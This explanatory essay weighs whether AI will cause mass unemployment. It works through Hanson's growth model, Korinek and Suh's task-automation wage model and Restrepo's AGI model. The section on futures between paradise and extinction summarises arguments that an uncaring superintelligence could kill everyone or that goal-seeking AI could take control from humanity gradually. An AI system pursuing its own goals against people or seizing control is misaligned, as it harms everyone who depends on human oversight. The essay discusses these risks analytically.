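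Some economists answer Leontief by citing comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, they argue, people will still be worth employing where they are least far behind. The essay on horses shows why this did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor's lead is smaller in ploughing. If the farmer has the horse plough one acre, the tractor has a fifth of its day free to haul ten more ton-miles. If haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse has earned $2, and if its upkeep is $1.50 a day, the farmer keeps it. Once tractors have pushed the price of haulage down to 10 cents, the horse earns $1 and the farmer sells it. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) recounts that every horse could always have gone on working at some wage,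 but that wage did not cover its feed.

The example of horses both supports and weakens Yudkowsky's claim that lasting mass unemployment requires AI that can do nearly everything. Horses kept working after canals and railways replaced them at some tasks, and were displaced only by an engine that could replace them generally. But the engine only had to make their remaining work worth less than their upkeep, even if horses were still better value for some tasks. Similarly, AI could cause mass unemployment while there was still work for people to do, if that work paid less than they needed to live on or less than the legal minimum wage.

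Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, thinks people will fare better than horses did when engines replaced them. Engines outperformed horses by a similar margin at nearly every job, but AI's advantage over people varies greatly from task to task, which leaves people more room to specialise. People can also use new machines to become more productive, which horses could not do. And people own the AI, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

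AI's uneven lead over people may only delay job losses. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses at many tasks, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1950 the horse population was 70% below its peak. A more important difference between people and horses is that people can own property, but this helps someone without property only if owners want what that person has to sell. Tabarrok's worst case is that AI's intelligence stagnates while robots improve. Fairly expensive robots of roughly human ability would then take many jobs without speeding up technology or making society much richer. Tabarrok considers this unlikely, but if it happened, mass unemployment would result from AI stopping short of superintelligence.

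### Hanson's slow takeover

Yudkowsky did think mass unemployment was possible if AI improved gradually, passing the equivalent of an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and making more of the population unemployable at each stage. For that case he deferred to the model in economist Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which assumes that computers steadily get cheaper. At first they are too expensive to replace people and are used only where they make workers more productive. Later they become cheap enough to do people's jobs.

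While people do the work, their wages rise with output per head. Once machine workers are worth buying, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the job, so wages fall along with the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years. A salary of $60,000 would then drop to $30,000 after two years, $15,000 after four and $3,750 after eight. Meanwhile the economy would boom. In the model, the yearly growth rate of output is

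g = (a + h·n + m·c) / (1 − k − m)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), n is the growth of the human population (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%). The letters h, m and k measure how much output depends on human labour, computers and all other capital. Hanson sets these at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Output then grows by 2.07 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, and doubles every 16 years. When machines take over human work, h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 10.4 / 0.23, or 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months, because most work now depends on computers, which rapidly get cheaper and which investors can buy in any quantity, instead of on a slowly growing population.

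In a more realistic version, machines take over one type of job after another. If people's advantage over machines is three times as large in jobs they do relatively well as in jobs they do relatively badly, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Even this gradual change would leave workers little time to retrain.

In Hanson's model, people's incomes can rise quickly even as their wages collapse, provided they own a constant share of capital. Wages can also recover if customers insist that real people provide some services. If 5% of the economy were reserved for such work, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would rise with output.

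All of this assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace, however many machine workers there are. Hanson chose this assumption to keep the estimates conservative. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, lowering h only from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. The gradual takeover that Yudkowsky feared least therefore comes from a model that leaves out AI's effect on the pace of invention, an effect he expected to decide the outcome.

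### Would AI improve itself before it took the jobs?

Hanson had already challenged the idea of runaway self-improvement in a 2008 debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build better ones still. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a head start with tools that improve tools, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks it didn't race ahead of everyone else because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

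Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly each improvement helps produce the next. Engelbart's tools helped the researchers but did not make them think faster. AI that did the research itself would remove that limit, but not the need for many small discoveries. If each discovery takes a long experiment on expensive chips, faster thinking helps less. So even if AI can improve itself, it may not do so quickly enough to become superintelligent before employers have replaced most of their staff.

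Employers' slowness to change is usually considered reassuring, but in Yudkowsky's argument it is a reason for alarm. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites electricity, which took decades to benefit businesses because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that rewrites its own code can improve without waiting for such changes, so the longer employers take, the more time AI has to reach superintelligence while most people are still at work.

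People who expect a gradual takeoff dispute this order. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the view of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. AI would have to be doing a great deal of the world's work by then, so there would be time for large job losses before any superintelligence. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

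Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that companies have more to gain from AI that does ordinary work than from AI that does research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, and R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Epoch AI therefore expects several disruptive waves of automation before AI transforms science. It also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, it judged that just six need only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

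The example of the medical scientist weakens predictions about science as a whole more than it weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because self-improvement requires AI to automate only AI research, most of which people do at a computer. The comparison of spending also matters less here, because an AI company can immediately use its best system for its own research, even if selling the system to offices would eventually earn more. Epoch AI's stronger objection to an early explosion is that AI research also needs large amounts of computing power for experiments, and AI cannot get more chips through reasoning alone.

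### Why science might come before unskilled work

In *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, Karnofsky reaches a conclusion similar to Yudkowsky's without assuming that AI improves itself. He considers how much AI would have to do to make even low-skilled workers permanently unemployable. Self-driving trucks would force more than three million Americans to look for other work, but to keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for. Otherwise, they might look after people who want human company, do fiddly work that suits human hands, interview their neighbours for a survey or work on small farms that wealthy customers like. Some of these jobs might pay well if automation had made the rest of society much richer.

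AI that could close off all of these options would need human-level language, reasoning, fine motor control and social skill. AI that automated science and technology might need less fine motor control and social skill. Karnofsky calls such a system PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It could arrive while every truck driver still had skills that people would pay for, and it could bring explosive growth or human extinction without making anyone unemployable first. Karnofsky suggests that people expect machines to replace unskilled workers before scientists because they assume that what is hard for people will also be hard for AI.

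Epoch AI's list of laboratory tasks challenges this, because much of science requires manual work. Karnofsky could reply that scientists might do that work while AI did the thinking, in which case science would speed up and laboratory technicians would be in demand. The argument has a bigger gap on jobs. Karnofsky considers workers who have no skill of any economic value, but unemployment could reach 15% or 20% well before workers were in that position. A 55-year-old driver who could in principle become a carer may not want to, may live in the wrong place, or may find that a hundred other drivers have applied. Karnofsky treats this as familiar, temporary displacement, but if AI kept taking over new kinds of work every few years, repeated displacement could feel permanent to the people going through it.

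### Futures between paradise and extinction

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would either let everyone live happily or kill everyone, depending on whether its designers had made it care about people. It would not trade shares for corporate owners while the poor got poorer, because it could design its own technology and rearrange matter as it liked, without needing customers or money. If it did not care about people, it would use the atoms in their bodies for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He compares asking about its effect on the job market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China.

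That leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence does what its owners tell it to. The owners might not want to kill anyone but have little interest in supporting billions of people whose work they no longer need. Yudkowsky thinks designers are unlikely to build such a system, since making one that reliably obeys a company is nearly as hard as making one that is kind to everybody. But it remains possible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects very rapid progress in AI, yet Fortune (2026) reports that he warned of a similar outcome in a January 2026 essay, a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or work for very low wages.

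The bad outcome could also come slowly. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) argues that if AI systems with their own goals become better than people at everything, including investing, persuasion and politics, people will lose their jobs for the same reason that they lose everything else. Humanity could lose control "in a trillion small familiar ways" instead of in one attack, and mass unemployment would be one of the most visible. On this view, people who fear for their jobs have noticed part of a larger danger.

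Even in Yudkowsky's good outcome, where a kind superintelligence does all the work, hardly anyone would have a job, though nobody would be poor. He rules out only "poverty-stricken unemployed humans hanging around being sad", which addresses lost income but not the loss of being needed.

The comparison with the Moon concerns the size of the effects, and it holds even if unemployment comes first. Someone who expected the Moon to hit the Earth next year would not worry much about tariffs. But Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three, which leaves good reason to plan for the other two-thirds, in which advanced AI spends years in an economy that people still run. Given those odds, it is reasonable to fear job loss, though not as the greatest danger.

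### What has happened since 2013

In 2013 Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become a significant cause of lasting unemployment within 15 years, or by 2028, and so far it has not. Amodei's more alarming forecast, from May 2025, is still unresolved. He said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later, according to Fortune, he had softened this and stressed that automating most of a job can multiply what the worker produces.

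Yudkowsky was less successful in foreseeing how AI would develop. He guessed that it would shoot past human level before moderately advanced systems had time to crowd people out of the economy, and he gave little attention to what such systems might do as products. AI became a mass commercial product before any intelligence explosion. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quotes him on why AI companies are spending so much on data centres: "They're doing it to sell employers $2,000 a month subscriptions." In the 2013 argument, adoption by businesses is the slow alternative to self-improvement, but AI companies are now buying the chips on which any self-improvement would run because they expect to sell AI to employers.

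These events do not refute the claim that superintelligence would come before mass unemployment. That claim is about AI that can do nearly all jobs, and the AI on sale still does only part of most jobs. AI has also spread faster inside AI companies such as Anthropic than in most workplaces, as the argument requires.

AI also did not advance in order from the least skilled work to the most skilled. It mastered much of programming and textbook knowledge while it still could not do many manual jobs, and the clearest signs of reduced hiring are among young people in office jobs. This fits Karnofsky's view that different tasks are hard for machines than for people. The steadily accelerating growth that Hanson described has not arrived on the schedule he once thought plausible either. The 2001 paper cites his earlier projection that the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years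 around 2025, but growth in 2026 is far slower.

Yudkowsky's predicted order would be wrong if AI became able to do most paid work, employers replaced their staff with it, and it then stayed near human level for several years. The prediction would hold if AI systems took over AI research and became far more capable than people while most offices were still working out how to use the previous version.

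## What happens to wages as machines take over more tasks?

If AI stayed near human level for several years, machines would do many tasks but not all of them, and wages could rise or fall. Economists use task models to work out whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is stronger at each stage of automation.

In an early task model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, firms replace workers with machines in one task after another, wherever wages are high enough to make the machine worth buying. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added the creation of new tasks for people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites their estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but made up for only about half of them over the next thirty years. Korinek and Suh build on both models to ask what happens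 to wages as machines come close to doing everything. They leave out new tasks because they regard new jobs as new combinations of old tasks.

### The model

Korinek and Suh line up all tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking on two legs over rough ground is much higher, although people find it easy. At any moment there is a cut-off. Either machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do the ones above it. The cut-off rises as computing improves. The fraction of tasks below it is called Φ (phi), so Φ = 0.7 means that machines can do 70% of tasks. Total output is

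Y = A · [K^((σ−1)/σ) · Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the amount of capital, including machines of every kind, L is the amount of labour, and A is general productivity. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh assume it is below one, so each task is needed. The formula applies while firms use people only for tasks that machines cannot do. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output.

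With σ = 0.5, A = 1, L = 1 and K = 10, the formulas become much simpler:

Y = 1 / (Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²)

wage = Y² · (1−Φ)²

For example, this economy might have 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, with each machine as good as one worker at any task it can do. Output per worker and the wage both start at 1, when machines can't do any of the tasks.

| Tasks automated | Machines on each automated task | Workers on each human task | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
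|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70 | 14 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90 | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

### Why wages rise, fall and then stop falling

At the start the machines are idle. Once they can do 50 tasks, each of those tasks has 20 machines, and the workers who used to do them move to the other 50, which now have two people each instead of one. Output depends mostly on whatever is scarcest, so it rises to 3.6, much closer to the 2 people on each human task than to the 20 machines on each automated one. Because workers are scarcer than machines, one more worker adds a lot to output, and workers still receive 91% of all income when machines do half the tasks.

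As automation continues, each newly automated task brings a smaller gain. The seventieth task goes from about three workers to about 14 machines, but the ninetieth goes only from nine workers to 11 machines. Displaced workers also crowd into fewer tasks, so an extra worker adds less. At around 70% automation, crowding starts to outweigh the gains from automation, and the wage falls from 4.7 back to 1 as machines take over the next 21 tasks.

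The fall stops when every task has 11 machines or 11 people on it, because a worker is then worth exactly as much as a machine. This happens when

Φ = K / (K + L)

which is 10/11, or about 91%, in the example. Past this threshold labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks still need people. If machines could do 95 tasks, 55 workers would be enough for the last five, and the other 45 would work alongside machines for the same pay. Output would stay at 11, since the economy would have no more machines or workers than before. Workers end up with the wage they started with in an economy eleven times as rich, and 91% of its income goes to whoever owns the machines.

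Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses the same idea of scarcity to explain why wages are high today. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce resource, and populations grew until people earned barely enough to survive. Industrialisation made capital plentiful and labour the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose roughly twentyfold along with output. Labour is not guaranteed to stay scarce, and the threshold marks the point at which it would stop being so.

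The elasticity of substitution affects the wage's path to the threshold, but not the threshold itself. With an elasticity of 0.2, which makes tasks even worse substitutes for each other, the wage climbs to about 6.8 when 82% of tasks are automated, then falls by 85% as the next nine percentage points of tasks are automated. With an elasticity of 2, it would peak at only about 2.2, with roughly 35% of tasks automated. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, which comes from an estimate by Anders Humlum across three broad groups of occupations. Economists disagree on the right figure, and other estimates range from below one to above it.

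If the elasticity is low, rising pay is weak evidence that workers are safe, because in the 0.2 case wages would peak just before the collapse.

### The race between automation and investment

The example so far keeps the number of machines fixed, which is close to the worst case for workers. The yearly return on a machine rises from about 0.25 when 70% of tasks are automated to 1 at the threshold, which gives people a reason to build more machines, and more machines make labour scarce again. With 2,000 machines instead of 1,000 when 91 tasks were automated, each automated task would have 22 machines, while each human task would still have 11 people. The wage would be about 3.3 instead of 1, and labour would stay scarce until 95% of tasks were automated.

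With unlimited machines, the wage could in theory reach 1/(1−Φ)², where Φ is the share of tasks automated, or 10,000 when that share is 99%. Nobody would build that many machines, because the return on each would fall to zero, but the figure shows how much the last few tasks matter. When machines can also do the final 1%, the wage drops to 1, and Korinek and Suh prove that no amount of saving can prevent the drop. After that, wages depend on what else is scarce.

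Before that point, wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh conclude that if automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. They calculate how slow it must be in an economy where human tasks never run out completely. The rate of automation is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 9% a year, about 41% of today's human tasks would be left after ten years, and at 18%, about 17%.

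The limit on investment comes from a short calculation. In the paper's numerical example, A is 0.5, so when machines do nearly everything, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Wear and tear takes 0.1 and people's impatience to consume accounts for another 0.04, which leaves 0.36. Because people also dislike putting off too much of their spending, capital grows at half that rate, or 18% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, long-run wage growth then follows two simple rules:

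- Up to 9% automation a year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation. Automating 1% a year gives 2% wage growth, and 9% gives 18%.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages grow at twice the gap between 18% and the rate of automation. Automating 12% a year gives 12% wage growth, 15% gives 6%, and 18% gives none.

When automation is slow, people build machines faster than new uses for them appear, so each newly automated task puts plentiful capital to work. Faster automation can create new uses more quickly than people can build the machines, and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. If automation exceeds 18% a year, wages fall to the level of A and stay there. At 12% a year, wages would double about every six years, but output would grow by 18% a year, so workers' share of income would shrink towards zero.

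These percentages are illustrations. No large economy has sustained growth close to 18% a year, and the result depends heavily on how much a unit of capital produces. If it produced 0.3 units a year instead of 0.5, wages would grow fastest when automation advanced at 4% a year and would stop growing at 8%. Under such changes, there is still a pace of automation at which wages grow fastest, and it depends on how fast people can build machines.

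Korinek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, which covers the years to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by the start of that year. If the stock of capital grows by 1% for every 1% rise in what it earns, average wages end up 9% lower than they would have been without AI. If capital grows by 3% instead, wages end up 10% higher, and if investors supply any amount at the usual return, wages end up 30% higher. The researchers chose 3%, a larger response than five years of ordinary saving would produce, because the capital needed is mainly computing power, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

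The size of the savings from automation also matters, because AI that is barely cheaper than people can be worse for wages than AI that is far cheaper. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and AI does it for $95. The lawyer loses $100 of work, but the economy saves only $5, so there is little extra spending to raise demand for other labour. If AI did the review for $20, the lawyer would lose the same amount, but the economy would save $80. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that replace workers but save little.

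In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, new investment can also hurt workers before it helps them. Suppose AI becomes able to do a batch of office tasks overnight, but the chips to run it do not yet exist. People keep doing the tasks at first, so the shortage of chips protects pay for a while. As companies add chips, they replace some of these workers, who compete for other jobs and lower wages. Once chips have replaced everyone doing those tasks, adding more raises output without displacing more workers, and wages recover.

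### Four simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths that differ only in how quickly tasks become automatable. In all four, machines start out doing 61% of tasks and workers start out receiving 66% of income. With the paper's starting values, the wage starts at about 1.4 and can collapse to 0.5, which would leave workers with a little over a third of their original pay.

In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain. Output grows at about 2% a year and wages grow at nearly the same rate, much as they have in advanced countries over the past century. Labour's share of income falls slightly. According to an article published by the IMF, displaced workers in this scenario move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones.

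The second and third scenarios reach AGI after 20 years and five years, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for when it might arrive. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly at first and collapse after about year 14. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Both collapses happen before full automation. If human tasks disappear at a steady pace, about 12% of all tasks would still be done only by people in year 14 of the slower scenario, and about 16% in year three of the faster one. Wages can collapse with more human tasks left in the faster scenario because there has been less time to build machines. After the collapse, output grows by 18% a year, enough to increase more than fivefold in a decade, while wages stay at their new low level.

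In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large part of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains, perhaps because laws or customs protect them. Wages collapse early, much as they do in the five-year scenario. Around year nine, investment has produced enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to grow.

For a worker, the timing may matter as much as the eventual outcome. In the fourth scenario, a 55-year-old whose pay collapsed in year three would be past 60 when it began to recover, and might have retired before it regained its old level. The scenarios are also hard to tell apart as they unfold. For the first decade or so, wages on the 20-year path to AGI could look like business as usual. After three years, someone whose wages had just collapsed could not tell from their pay whether they were in the third scenario, where wages stay down, or the fourth, where they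 recover. That depends on which tasks machines still cannot do, and whether slightly better AI could do them.

Korinek and Suh attach no probabilities to the four paths. They show that scarce natural resources would worsen the outlook for wages, that AI-driven research could improve it, and that a government could support wages by reserving jobs for people or slowing automation.

### What the model takes as given

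Korinek and Suh choose the pace of automation in their model, so it doesn't respond to wages. In practice, companies have less reason to automate when wages are low, which might make a collapse in wages less severe.

Korinek and Suh also assume that one typical household owns all the machines and supplies all the labour, so when its wages collapse, its income from capital more than makes up for the loss. Someone who rents a flat and owns no shares would have only the collapsed wage. The main model also treats all workers as identical. In a variation where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns ever higher wages, while everyone whom machines have overtaken earns the same low wage. Those who had invested most in their skills lose the most when machines overtake them.

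Finally, the model assumes that markets are perfectly competitive and that workers can change tasks instantly, without retraining, moving to another city or going without pay. The second assumption is a strong one. In the economy with 100 workers, about 70 must leave their tasks and crowd into the remaining nine as the wage falls from its peak to the threshold. Because wages can also fall freely, the model can produce very low pay but never unemployment.

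### How low wages turn into unemployment

If something keeps wages from falling far enough, employers hire fewer people instead. Suppose that in the same economy with 91 tasks automated, where the wage would otherwise be 1, the law sets a minimum wage of 2, which is less than half what workers earned at the peak. Employers would hire only about 67 of the 100 workers, because the other 33 would each add less than 2 to output. A third of the workforce would be unemployed, but unlike in a recession, total output would be only about 4% lower.

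Wages can be slow to fall even when no law holds them up. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, partly because it causes resentment. Pay for new hires adjusts much more easily, and people who lose a job and find another typically earn 10% to 20% less. Korinek and colleagues allow for both by assuming that each year, office and professional wages close half the gap to the level at which everyone would have work. Companies lay off workers who are not worth employing at the current wage.

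The people laid off then need to find other work, and many cannot easily do so, since it takes time for a software engineer, for example, to retrain as an electrician. In normal times, 19% of unemployed office and professional workers who find a job move into another kind of work, such as construction or care. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that searching for jobs outside one's old field is about a quarter as effective as usual, since many people would be looking at once for jobs that did not yet exist. By the start of 2030 in this scenario, pay for office and professional work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and 17.9% of these workers are unemployed, compared with 11.9% of all workers. People whose work AI cannot do have become scarce, and their wages are 34% higher.

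How fast wages adjust affects both pay and unemployment, even if nothing else changes. If office and professional pay could fall at once to the level that employs everyone, it would end up 42% lower, and only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If pay took seven years to close half the gap to that level, it would be nearly 3% higher than without AI, but 24% of these workers would have no job. Slow wage cuts protect the people who keep their jobs at the expense of those who lose them. Seeing the damage in each case therefore requires tracking average pay as well as unemployment.

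These scenarios come from researchers at an institute run by an AI company, who do not call them forecasts. Unemployment could be worse than they calculate, because their model leaves out the risk that people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause further layoffs. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would eliminate some of the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

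Much of the unemployment in this model is temporary. It would fade if AI stopped taking over new work, because wages would finish adjusting and people would find other jobs. It would last only if automation kept displacing people faster than they could change jobs, or if the wage at which everyone would have work stayed below the legal minimum or, as with the horses, below the cost of living.

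## Would people still be paid to work if machines could do everything?

Even if machines could do every task, employers might still pay people, because a person who works saves the compute a machine would otherwise use. Restrepo uses this idea to model an economy with AGI. In the model, people still earn wages, which are on average higher than they would have been without AI, but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Whether the wages would be enough to live on depends largely on land, energy and raw materials, which the main model leaves out.

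Besides AGI, Restrepo assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy that machines need. In the model, machines can also replace work that seems to require a human touch, though replacing it is more expensive. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired.

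That is less convincing where customers pay to see a person do something. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades, yet people still watch human players, and a faster program doesn't draw a bigger crowd. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point about athletes. They add that this may not matter much for the economy as a whole, which could keep growing even if machines did only some of the work, as long as the work left to people never became too valuable.

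### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Likely examples are feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without the work becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

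A bottleneck is similar to a weak link, but the definition also includes tasks that do not cap output, as long as the value of doing more of them would grow without limit. The word has caused confusion. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin recall that economists at the conference where Restrepo presented the work wanted another name. To those economists, a bottleneck was a small step in today's work that still needs a person, such as giving an AI system a bank account number.

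Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people maintained the power grid while AI did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, an extra hour of maintenance would become more and more valuable. The amount of compute needed to replace that hour would stay the same, and a unit of compute would not become more valuable as compute became more plentiful. At some point the hour would be worth more than the compute, so machines would start doing some of the maintenance, though people could continue to do it too.

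Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to automate. A café might keep its waiters because the compute that could replace them earns more in fusion research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as the chapter's main conclusion, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" and does not estimate how much of today's work is supplementary. If none of it is, machines end up doing some of every kind of work. Supplementary work such as customer support is not safe in the short run either, since Goldman Sachs already sees AI reducing employment there.

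### Why compute and labour add up

A made-up economy with 100 workers shows how the model sets wages. It has two kinds of work, design and repairs, and both are bottlenecks. With each measured by the number of workers it would take, output is

output = 2 × √(design × repairs)

Without AI, 50 people do each kind of work, output is 100 and everyone earns 1.

Then AI learns to do both. Replacing a designer takes one unit of compute and replacing a repairer takes four. People save more compute by doing repairs, so all 100 of them do repairs, which is worth as much as 400 extra units of compute. If Q is the amount of compute and there are at least 400 units of it, the best plan is to devote half of the combined total, Q + 400, to each kind of work. That produces (Q + 400)/2 of design and, because repairs take four times as much compute, (Q + 400)/8 of repairs. Putting these into the first formula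 gives

output = ½ × (Q + 400)

Before AI, design and repairs multiplied each other, and people had to do both. Now the contributions of people and compute add together, because either can do any of the work. Restrepo proves that this holds however the kinds of bottleneck work combine, as long as doubling all of them doubles output.

Each unit of compute adds ½ to output, so a worker who saves four units earns 2. No employer would pay more, because four units of compute would do the same repairs for 2. Competition would also keep the wage from falling below 2, because hiring the worker would save an employer that much on compute. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them. If their pay rose to that level, employers would use machines instead.

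| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 2,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 20,000 | 2 | 1% |

The labour share falls because the amount of compute grows while the number of workers stays the same. Workers are no poorer in the last row than in the first, but almost all the extra income goes to the owners of compute. If AI became a hundred times more efficient at both kinds of work, the labour share would fall further, though the wage would still be 2. Replacing a repairer would take only 0.04 units of compute, but each unit would be worth a hundred times as much.

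### How small the labour share could become

For the real economy, Restrepo calculates an upper limit:

labour share ≤ human compute / (total compute + human compute)

Human compute is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. Restrepo measures it using estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the higher figure, ten billion people perform 10^28. The labour share could then be at most one half when total compute is also 10^28, and about 1% when it is 10^30. Restrepo cites 10^54 as a possible long-run total, which would leave labour almost nothing. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, which is ten billion times too low by the higher estimate.

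The world is still far from these totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million of NVIDIA's H100s were operating at the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the total was about 1.6 × 10^22, equal to only 16,000 brains at the higher estimate. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, it would reach 10^28 around 2040 and 10^30 around 2045.

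Those are not forecasts of when the labour share would fall, because the limit applies only once machines do all bottleneck work. The number of operations a brain performs is also a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could support at least millions of expert-level AI researchers. That implies something like one chip for each researcher, or a thousandth of the higher brain figure. If office work needs that little compute, labour's share of income from it could shrink much sooner, though physical work may need far more compute.

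Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing so quickly. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without better chips or algorithms, doubling compute means doubling spending, which can make automation too expensive even where it is technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

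Another of their examples is now out of date. They pointed out that the best AI system scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person scored 62%. They suggested that closing such gaps might take enormous amounts of compute. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The labour share would not vanish if machines could never do some kind of bottleneck work. In the example, if AI could design but never repair, workers would keep receiving half of all income however much compute there was. Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical work may be like this, because movement and perception come easily to people but take machines a lot of computation. In his own numerical example, machines take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work only after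 92.

But he assumes that compute grows by 22% a year. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, the 92 years would shrink to about 19. A very high cost of automation only delays the fall in the labour share. The share would avoid falling only if machines could never do the work or if compute stopped growing.

Benzell thinks it more than 90% likely that labour's share of income will be far lower a century after AGI, perhaps 5% to 20%, compared with about 60% today. He thinks it less than 10% likely that the share will be below 1%, partly because some payments have to go to a person. In a Jewish ceremony for firstborn sons, for example, the parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin replies that a virtual priest is easy to imagine, but also expects the share to stay above 1%.

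### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo proves that, under certain conditions, AGI cannot push total wages below what they would have been without it. The proof starts with a hypothetical small group of workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, who move to a zone without AI and work in the old way. In the example, ten people in the zone would produce 10, as they did before. Outside the zone they add 20 to output, so moving would reduce the total.

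The same argument holds in general, even if nobody sets up the zone. A competitive economy arranges its work so that no rearrangement would raise output, so workers who moved to the zone couldn't produce more there than the economy would lose elsewhere. Their output in the zone would equal their old wages, and the output they add outside it equals their new wages, so the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

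The proof covers only total pay, so some workers can still earn less. Suppose the 50 designers in the example could not learn to do repairs. Each would save one unit of compute and earn 0.5, half as much as before AI. The 50 repairers would each earn 2, twice as much as before. Average pay would still rise from 1 to 1.25.

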